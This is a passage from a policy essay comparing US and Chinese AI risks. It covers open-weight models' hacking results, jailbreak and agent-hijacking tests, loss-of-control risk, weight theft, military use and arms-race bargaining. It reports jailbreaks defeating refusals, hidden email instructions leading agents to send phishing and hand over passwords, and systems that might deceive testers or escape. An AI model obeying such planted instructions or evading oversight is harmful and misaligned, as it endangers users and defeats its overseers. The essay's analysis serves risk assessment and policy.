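The developer of a closed model can also ban users and screen their requests with separate programs called classifiers, but an open-weight developer has to rely on measures such as refusal training, which AISI says are often easy to reverse. Attackers may not need to reverse them, since AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals of some hacking tasks by asking again a few times.

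Kimi K3 gives the best idea of what an attacker can now download. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI let it attempt the 32-step attack on a simulated company network ten times, and it completed the attack once. The two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten. The agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. A real company would probably be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built-in route of attack.

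K3 did worse on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. K3 never built the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

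The agencies switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. A criminal using the public versions would face those safeguards, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. Moonshot has since released K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack*.

Hardware limits who can use open-weight models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says people can run open-weight AI themselves "provided you have the hardware". K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. That requirement excludes some lone attackers, but not a criminal group that can rent servers.

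Some accounts exaggerate how close Chinese models are to the most dangerous American ones. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as almost as proficient as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. When CAISI measured the related skill of exploiting flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

American companies have published models too. *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (The Diplomat, 2024) reports that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), used an open model from Meta. Meta replied that this broke its terms and conditions, but Meta had no way to enforce them. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, however.

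The Chinese government has known for some time that open-source models can be abused. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about such abuse in the September 2025 version of TC260's safety framework. The government still let companies publish V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from this that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

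China may restrict its most capable open models even without pressure from Washington. A Lawfare article predicts that Chinese regulators will do so eventually, because hackers will use the models in ways that embarrass the Communist Party. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Beijing may introduce different rules for different tiers of model. Companies have also begun to act. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and steps by Kimi's developer to curb offensive hacking in October.

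For hacking, then, the lag makes published models somewhat less dangerous if defenders use the time. For biological weapons it mostly delays the danger.

### How readily Chinese models help an attacker

The best-known comparison comes from CAISI's tests in September 2025 of three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's training to refuse. US reference models responded to 8%.

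CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the 94% figure. It measures how often the model responded, and a response can be wrong or useless to a criminal. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes, so the figure does not reflect any extra filters on DeepSeek's own service. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

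But a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had already found something similar. Fortune (2025) reports that they tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on the original R1, and it failed to block any of them. Fifty prompts is a small test, but with none blocked, more would probably not have changed the conclusion.

The 94% figure is also a poor guide to newer Chinese models. In July 2026 CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The model refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it either. When CAISI used software to tailor attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American models.

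GLM-5.2 was much worse at refusing requests when the user didn't mention a criminal purpose. CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks with up to 300 turns each, and it never refused to continue. So an attacker who presents the work as ordinary engineering can get help without a jailbreak. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether these answers were correct.

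In these tests the American models ran with their developers' outer filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. This is a reasonable way to compare what an attacker could get from each model, because an attacker can run GLM-5.2 without filters and can't do that with a closed model. It would be an unfair way to compare how well the companies train their models to refuse.

Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models. This is weaker evidence than CAISI's published tests because Anthropic gives no percentages and competes with Moonshot, but it is consistent with CAISI's biological results for GLM-5.2.

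These tests all measure refusals, which matter less than whether the model makes an attacker more likely to succeed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how researchers can measure this in a "human uplift trial", where one group attempts a task with a model's help and a control group attempts it without. A model that confidently gave wrong answers about viruses would look dangerous in a refusal test but harmless in an uplift trial. The paper also calls the field of evaluation immature, because evaluators often disclose little about how they run their tests.

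On present evidence, Chinese open-weight models have weaker safeguards against deliberate misuse than American closed ones. The difference looks largest in biology, where China's lag also does the least to reduce the risk.

### Putting an unsafe system to work

Weak testing can cause a catastrophe even without a malicious user. Suppose a developer builds a system that can act on its own and mainly tests whether it does its job, without looking hard for signs that it would deceive its testers or break into other computers to reach a goal. The developer then connects the system to its own network or its customers' networks, and discovers the problem only after the system has done damage.

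Chinese companies have had less reason to look for such signs. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* explains that Beijing historically cared most about "content security", or stopping models from producing politically sensitive material. A company could therefore test a model at length before release and learn very little about whether the model would try to escape.

Anthropic says that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. These figures don't show how many laboratories tested their models, because a company might keep its results private, especially if a terrorist could use them to choose a model. More recently, according to CAISI, Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards.

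The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has broader evidence. Seven experts, including one based in Beijing, graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to early June. These are some of the grades:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | F |
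| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | F |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | F |

The last column covers, among other things, how a company plans to keep control of much more powerful systems. Chinese companies did badly there, but no company scored above D+. xAI also finished below two of the three Chinese companies overall, so American companies don't always have better practices. The index probably underrates secretive companies, since it relies on public material and a survey that Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer.

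Chinese law makes up for some of this. The earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that binding rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. But incident reporting helps most after something has gone wrong.

More Chinese organisations are checking AI models for catastrophic risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and warning signs of strategic deception in several. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduces a platform on which Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers around the world for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI concluded that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against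 loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold.

A less capable system is less able to escape or do much damage, so the lag reduces this danger at any given moment. It also gives Chinese developers time to learn from American accidents. If they don't use that time, they will face the same danger when their systems become as capable. They could even understand it less than the Americans did, because a company that gains an ability partly by distillation may skip some of the research that would have taught it how the ability can go wrong.

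### Letting someone steal a model

An intruder or a dishonest employee may steal the weights of a model that its developer considers too dangerous to publish, perhaps before the developer has finished adding safeguards. The thief then has everything an open-weight release would have provided, but the public may not know about the theft, so nobody prepares for the attacks.

There is little public evidence about how well Chinese laboratories guard their model weights, or whether they do it worse than American ones. RANE, relaying a Reuters report from July 2026, says Chinese officials discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. They were also considering export restrictions or licences for advanced models. These discussions show Beijing takes theft seriously, though officials may mostly want to protect Chinese companies' commercial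 secrets.

Theft adds little to the risk from a company that publishes its best model, since a thief would at most get the model a few weeks early or get an unfinished version. Theft matters more as Chinese companies keep more models closed. If Beijing responded to worries about open weights by telling companies not to publish, the safety of those models would depend on the companies' security, and perhaps on how well they could resist foreign intelligence agencies.

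The lag reduces this danger somewhat, because a criminal group or a third state that could rob either company equally easily would steal the better American model. If the Chinese company were much easier to rob, however, thieves might settle for its model, which could be good enough for making a pathogen or attacking badly maintained computers even if it was half a year behind.

### Rushing AI into military use

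Armed forces may adopt AI before they understand when it fails, because they fear the other side will gain an advantage. Suppose a navy uses a model to combine radar and intelligence reports during a confrontation. The model misclassifies an exercise as preparation for an attack. Its operators have seen it perform well in training and have only minutes to decide, so they accept the result and fire.

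Anthropic says the PLA is buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with hacking. It argues that a government could deploy a new ability within weeks. That would be too little time to discover how a model behaves when sensors fail or an enemy feeds it false information. CAISI's hijacking results give some reason for concern about false information, though CAISI tested office tasks, not weapons. The public doesn't know which versions the PLA uses or how it tests them.

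The United States is already using AI in war. The Future of Life Institute reports that AI-assisted targeting was prominent in the American campaign against Iran, which included strikes that killed many civilians. When reporters pressed Dario Amodei on Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used its system. He added that the use did not violate the company's limits, because a human had kept the final decision. This does not establish that AI caused the deaths, but it does show that even a model's developer may be unable to say what part the model played.

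Being behind in AI offers the least protection against accidental war. A military can start a war by mistake with a mediocre model, and a less reliable model may make such a mistake more likely. The lag also doesn't delay the danger much, because the American and Chinese armed forces already use AI. A state that believes it is losing might even deploy AI more hastily than the leader would.

### The incidents at American companies

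The serious incidents involving AI agents in 2026 came from American companies' systems, even though the United States was ahead of China. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI models, and an American company's system was behind the incident at Australia's Medicare portal.

This is partly to be expected, since the United States has the best models. The company with the best hacking model will usually be the first to find out what hundreds of copies of it do together. American companies also have more chips, so they can run more agents, and more can go wrong. Having better safety practices than a rival may not make up for that. American companies also do more safety testing, which can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a safety exercise.

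It is harder to conclude that Chinese systems are safer. American incidents reach the public through affected companies, outside investigators and journalists, while a Chinese company might report a similar one only to its regulator. A few known American incidents and no known Chinese ones therefore don't establish that accidents are more common in the United States.

The incidents weaken one version of the argument for talks, in which China is the main source of loss of control and the United States has the solutions to offer. The Future of Life Institute also found that four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

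On the other hand, Kimi K3's one complete run through the simulated network suggests that Chinese agents are close to being able to do real damage if they escaped. Kimi K3's developer can at least study what happened at Hugging Face before running large groups of such agents, while OpenAI had no comparable example to learn from.

### Whether time and scarce chips protect anyone

The lead helps defenders when they get access to the best models before attackers have anything similar. Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and some runs cost less than $50, according to the Future of Life Institute. Once developers have used it to repair a flaw, as Firefox's did, attackers can't use a later Chinese model to exploit that flaw against people who have updated their software.

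But not everyone installs updates promptly. ExploitBench gives models a flaw and its patch, which is roughly what an attacker has after a software company announces a repair. The attacker can study the patch to learn what was wrong, then look for machines still running the old version. A hospital with equipment it can't easily update might get little benefit from six months' notice. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations, even as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries warned that much faster cyber threats were months away.

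The lead can also shrink just when defenders need it. AISI measured the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and at 4 to 7 months in summer 2026. Defenders who need eight months for repairs might have finished in time in 2025 but would now be too late.

A shortage of computing power could protect people more permanently by keeping Chinese systems too weak to pose the worst dangers. A company needs many chips to train the strongest models, run experiments on them and operate thousands of agents. The shortage would matter most for a system that rapidly improves its successors, since each round of improvement would require more experiments. If Anthropic is right that an advantage in chips compounds into better algorithms, the lagging country might stay well behind in developing such a system.

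Export controls protect less against misuse. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability, including a dangerous one, with less computing power. Once a Chinese company has published a model, users can run it on their own chips. AISI found that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 performed similarly on its short hacking tasks, but each task that both solved reliably cost $0.28 with V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5. Export controls might delay the training of such a model, but they do very little to stop someone in a third country from renting a server to run it.

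A shortage of chips may even make developers less careful, because safety tests take up chips that could be used to train models or serve paying customers. There is no direct evidence that Chinese companies skip tests for this reason, but doing so would be an easy way to free up chips.

### Which country's risk matters more

A simple calculation helps show when the United States should care more about Chinese systems than its own. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose American systems have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, Chinese systems have a 6% chance, and the two are independent. If L is the leader's risk and F is the follower's, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

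1 − (1 − L)(1 − F) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.94 = 7.88%

Halving the Chinese risk through talks would lower the total risk more than making American systems perfectly safe. The total would fall to 4.94% in the first case, with American systems unchanged, and to 6% in the second. Even cutting the Chinese risk by a sixth, from 6% to 5%, would bring the total to 6.90%, slightly better than the 6.94% from halving the American risk.

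The answer changes if the leader's systems are more dangerous, or if defences improve during the lag. In the last row below, defences improve before Chinese models reach the dangerous level but after American models do, so they reduce the risk from Chinese models by two-thirds and leave the risk from American models unchanged.

| Invented case | Leader's risk | Follower's risk | Total | Total without the leader's risk | Total with the follower's risk halved |
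|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower more dangerous | 2% | 6% | 7.88% | 6% | 4.94% |
| Leader more dangerous | 6% | 2% | 7.88% | 2% | 6.94% |
| Defences improve during the lag | 2% | 2% | 3.96% | 2% | 2.98% |

Halving the follower's risk of causing a catastrophe (F) lowers the total risk more than eliminating the leader's (L) whenever F is greater than 2L/(1 + L). If the American risk is 2%, this requires a Chinese risk above about 3.9%, nearly twice as large. If the Chinese risk starts at 6%, defences would need to prevent a little over a third of it before eliminating the American risk became the better option.

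The assumption of independence is doubtful. Models in both countries use similar methods, and some Chinese models learn from American ones, so they could share a flaw. In the extreme case, Chinese systems would cause a catastrophe whenever American systems did. The total risk would then be 6%, and making only the American systems safe would not reduce it. The two risks could also affect each other. If American companies release models sooner because Chinese companies are close behind, part of the American 2% is a result of the race.

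Nobody has good estimates of L or F, but the evidence suggests that their ratio varies with the danger. For a pathogen made with the help of a downloaded model, the first row is the most plausible, since Chinese companies publish stronger models with weaker safeguards and defences take years to build. For loss of control, the second row seems more accurate in 2026, because American companies run the most capable agents and have had the known accidents. Hacking could belong in the first or third row, depending on how quickly people repair their software. American negotiators would therefore have the most to gain from changing how Chinese developers handle biological risks. On loss of control, Washington could for now do more by making American companies' systems safer than by negotiating.

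## Whether a lead makes an agreement easier or harder

People who want the United States to negotiate with China over AI disagree about when. Some would wait until the American lead has grown, so that the United States can negotiate from strength, and Anthropic expects Beijing to engage more productively then. Others would negotiate before the gap grows, while Beijing still thinks it can gain from a deal. Mathematical models of races bear on this dispute, as do the nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow, which took place at three times when the gap between the two sides was very different.

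### A race in which cutting corners helps

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

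The lead Δ is the difference in capability between the top two teams. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets a payoff of 1 − e. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the two top teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

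- It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to it on average.
- It can overtake the leader by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ.

The leader can raise its safety s until s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e. Beyond that point, the follower would rather race. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full result is s = min(1, Δ/e). Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula but argue for it in words.

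| Case | Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Lead doubled | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Enmity halved | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

In the first row, the follower expects 0.2 whether it races or not. If the leader tried to be safer by choosing 0.6, the follower would expect 0.3 from holding back and nearly 0.4 from overtaking, so it would race.

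Doubling the lead raises the leader's safety exactly as much as halving the enmity does, so both sides of the dispute can find support here. But if Washington doubled its lead by means that also doubled Beijing's enmity, the two effects would cancel out and the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. Nobody can convert these numbers into months of lead or degrees of hostility, but chip controls plausibly affect both the lead and the enmity.

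The model leaves out two possibilities that matter a great deal for the United States and China: that the loser still builds its own system, and that the follower catches up. Only the winner's safety counts, as a footnote in the paper makes explicit, so the model excludes the danger that a Chinese company would cause a catastrophe a year after an American company had safely reached the same capability. The teams' capabilities are also fixed, so the follower can't catch up by buying chips or copying the leader's AI model.

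### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk in their model is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A leader that learns its rival is close behind will take fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. This would be a reason to worry about a dialogue in which each country learns how far the other has got.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* and reach a more mixed conclusion. In their model, the state that performs better is more likely to win but can still lose. "Decisiveness" is their term for how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is extremely high, they get the same formula, Δ/e. When it is lower, the race is safer if both states' capabilities are public than if each state knows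 only its own. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close have less to gain from cutting corners on safety, because luck might still decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give the "missile gap" of the late 1950s as one example. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. When Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had built more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest disclosure might have prevented that race.

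Published estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI differ by only a few months, so talks about testing methods would tell each side little new about its size. Disclosing unreleased models would be riskier, especially if it showed that the two countries were level when both expected a small lead to be decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk, which makes the race more dangerous. Precautions still slow the side that takes them, but some of the benefit now goes to its rival. If enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows anyone's capability, their formula gives 45% less safety when both sides' precautions count equally than when only the winner's do, provided neither side was already completely safe. This version is closer to the real situation, and a lead protects people less in it.

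Governments may also have to choose whether to race at all, not just how careful to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause work on superintelligence or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. When they are nearly level, both race unless they fear a catastrophe very much. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other takes the opportunity to race. Both pause if their fear of losing control is strong enough. In some cases, each would pause if it could be sure that the other would too.

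The 15% is an assumption based on surveys of experts, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the asymmetry does not depend on the exact number. A lead makes stopping more attractive to the leader and can make it less attractive to the follower.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this kind of behaviour and found that falling behind led players to develop less safely. The accompanying calculations show why two rivals might need an agreement even if both are frightened. Two careful players each expect 59 points. A player who cuts corners against a careful one expects 121.6 points if it avoids disaster, so being careful is the better choice only if the risk of disaster is above about 51.5%. Against a player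 who cuts corners, being careful earns only 5.4 points and is the better choice only if the risk is above 92.1%. Between those two figures, either both players are careful or neither is, depending on what each thinks the other will do.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about the follower. In its model, a follower that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. So a lead may restrain a follower that can tolerate losing. The outcome again depends on hostility as well as on the size of the gap.

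### Promises that power can undo

Negotiators have to think about what an agreement will be worth in a few years, which these race models mostly leave out. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why states fight when both would do better to settle. One reason is that they hide or exaggerate their strength. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength, because no court can hold it to the promise.

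In an example with invented numbers, two rivals are dividing something of lasting value, worth 100 in total. If they fought today, the leader would have a 60% chance of taking everything, and each side would lose 5 by fighting. The leader expects 55 from a fight and the follower expects 35, so both would prefer a peaceful split of 60 to 40.

But suppose the leader's chance of winning will rise to 80% in a year. The follower will then expect only 15 from a fight, so the leader could cut the follower's share from 40 to a little over 15 and the follower would accept it. Because the follower can foresee this, it might prefer to fight now, when it expects 35, even though a 60–40 split that lasted would be better for both.

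States could "fight" over AI without going to war, for example by breaking an agreement on pacing or rushing out an untested system. On the military case, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the commitment problem would create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approached superintelligence.

Dario Amodei expects the American lead to widen over three to five years. If he is right, Beijing has reason to discount whatever Washington promises now, because a promise to share the benefits of AI in 2030 would depend on the goodwill of a much stronger United States. Beijing would prefer something that Washington could not take back, such as chips already installed in Chinese data centres.

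If the United States gave China chips in exchange for a safety agreement, it would strengthen China, which might later break the agreement. Powell (2006) shows that this kind of commitment problem arises when states bargain over things that affect their future bargaining power, as they did over Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938.

If China expects to catch up, Washington has reason to suspect that Beijing might accept a limit while it is behind and abandon it once it draws level. If Chris McGuire is right that China believes it can catch up, both governments may expect to bargain from a stronger position later. They can't both be right, but as long as both believe it, each has a reason to put off any agreement that limits capability.

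Better information would help with this problem. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro find that if rivals could fully observe each other's military investments, each could deter a dangerous shift in power before it happened. Such a shift can lead to war when those investments are secret. In AI, a rival can't be sure how large the gap is because some models are unreleased.

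Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager describe another way around the commitment problem in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the UN's nuclear agency. The follower gives up one dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons similarly agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Paying the follower instead may not work, because a leader that got far enough ahead could stop paying. Shared technology keeps the follower strong enough to resume racing if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honor the deal.

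When winning matters a great deal, their bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. This is a serious objection to waiting for the largest possible lead. Congress also seems unlikely to accept the bargain, since American policy is moving towards giving China less access to AI technology.

### Whether the follower could sabotage the leader

A follower might also try to stop the leader from pulling further ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state might begin with cyberattacks on the rival's project and, if those failed, go as far as missile strikes on its data centres. If this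 argument is right, a large lead is less useful than it looks, and the leader has a reason to accept limits before its rivals feel desperate.

Deterrence works only if each country knows when the other is close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether they would know. Spies can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter as much and are harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might also happen too quickly to detect, or in one of many laboratories that nobody was watching closely. A state could therefore miss the decisive project or attack a harmless one. Spying to monitor a rival also looks much like spying to steal from it.

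*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence but expects sabotage to delay AI rather than stop it. It also warns that if developers made their systems very resistant to hacking, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which is much more likely to start a war. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, says this kind of deterrence assumes that outsiders can detect and interrupt progress before anyone builds an AI smarter than people.

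*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that states will have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, because a country that alone possessed superintelligence might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. This explains why a follower would want to act, but it doesn't help the follower judge when to do so.

When the United States leads by six to eight months, threatening sabotage gives Beijing little leverage. A missile strike on an American data centre would risk nuclear war, and a cyberattack might delay one company for a while. The threat would be more believable if China thought it was about to lose permanently. Even before then, suspicion of sabotage could cause trouble, because officials might blame a rival when a large AI system failed for no obvious reason. An incident channel would at least let them ask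 the other government whether it was involved.

Researchers at RAND have looked for ways to make the follower less desperate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry resilient to disruption, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurance. In the race model, a country confident of surviving a rival's success has a lower e.

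### 1946: a monopoly and no agreement

In the summer of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could lead to weapons and inspect all others. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

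Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out how to enforce the ban. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

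Each side asked the other to give up its advantage first. In July 1946 President Truman wrote to Baruch that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Under Baruch's plan he would have had to stop the programme and let inspectors in while the Americans still had their weapons. Even after destroying them, the Americans would still have known how to make more.

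The case counts against the view that a big enough lead gets the follower to agree, but it is only one case. Stalin might have rejected any plan that let foreigners inspect his country, and the American lead in AI is nothing like a monopoly. The argument about who goes first applies best to AI, since a freeze would leave the United States with both its better models and the knowledge of how to build them.

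### 1963: a clear lead and modest agreements

By 1963 the United States had more than six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, yet in June of that year the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. The hotline did not require either side to give up weapons, and both had seen the need for it during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when important messages between their leaders took hours to arrive.

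The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain in August 1963. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The negotiators had wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. Washington wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would accept no more than two or three. Allowing underground tests removed the need for inspections, because each country could detect tests in the air from outside the other's borders.

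The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty protected the American nuclear lead. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that it would prolong American technological superiority by confining Soviet tests to underground sites, where the United States had more experience. Khrushchev accepted it anyway. His scientists had already carried out a huge series of atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962, and both governments were under pressure over radioactive fallout. Each country later carried out more tests underground than it had conducted in total before the treaty.

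China, which had no bomb yet, refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. It denounced the treaty as an attempt to preserve a nuclear monopoly and tested its first weapon in October 1964. Some Chinese observers are now similarly suspicious of the timing of American proposals on AI.

A hotline would work for AI almost as it did for nuclear weapons. The test ban is a less exact model, but negotiators could follow its example by looking for dangerous acts that outsiders can see. Anyone can tell when a company publishes a model's weights, but training a model internally is harder to detect, much like testing a bomb underground. The motives are less comparable, because fallout harmed both countries' own citizens immediately, while the worst harms from AI are still mostly forecasts.

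### 1972: near parity and limits on weapons

In January 1964, when the United States was far ahead, President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union said no. In May 1972 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements, which included a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. By then the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States had 1,054. The United States still had more warheads and better technology, so the overall balance was fairly even.

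The other part of SALT I was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Both sides feared that defences would force them to build still more missiles to get through. They could check each other's launchers and large radars by satellite, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

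The SALT I agreements of 1972 did not limit MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. The United States was ahead in this technology and began deploying it in 1970. The Americans proposed a ban on testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets, who had not yet tested MIRVs, proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have allowed testing. By the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union was deploying its own MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations for Nixon, later said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

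An American official might be similarly tempted to leave the most advanced AI abilities out of an agreement because the United States has them first. With a US lead of six to eight months, China would probably catch up much faster than the Soviet Union did on MIRVs.

Roussel and colleagues find parity very dangerous, but it helped in 1972, probably because a few hundred extra missiles would not have let either country win. Each could have destroyed the other even after absorbing a first strike, so being slightly behind was tolerable. If a small lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, near parity would instead push both countries to race. Nobody knows whether a small lead could do that, and the two governments may not agree on it.

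### What to negotiate now and what might wait

A lead makes it easier for the United States to accept agreements that don't reduce that lead, such as a channel for communicating about incidents or a ban on something each side can observe from outside. China can accept them too if the danger they address also threatens China. A two-year lead would not make such agreements any easier to reach, so there is no good reason to wait for one before negotiating them.

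Freezes, equal slowdowns and pauses get harder to agree on as the lead grows, because the follower would have to trust a leader that may soon be strong enough to change the terms. A narrower gap makes them easier, as long as neither side thinks a small advantage would decide the contest. If the United States built the lead that Anthropic wants, China would probably be less willing to agree to limit AI capabilities.

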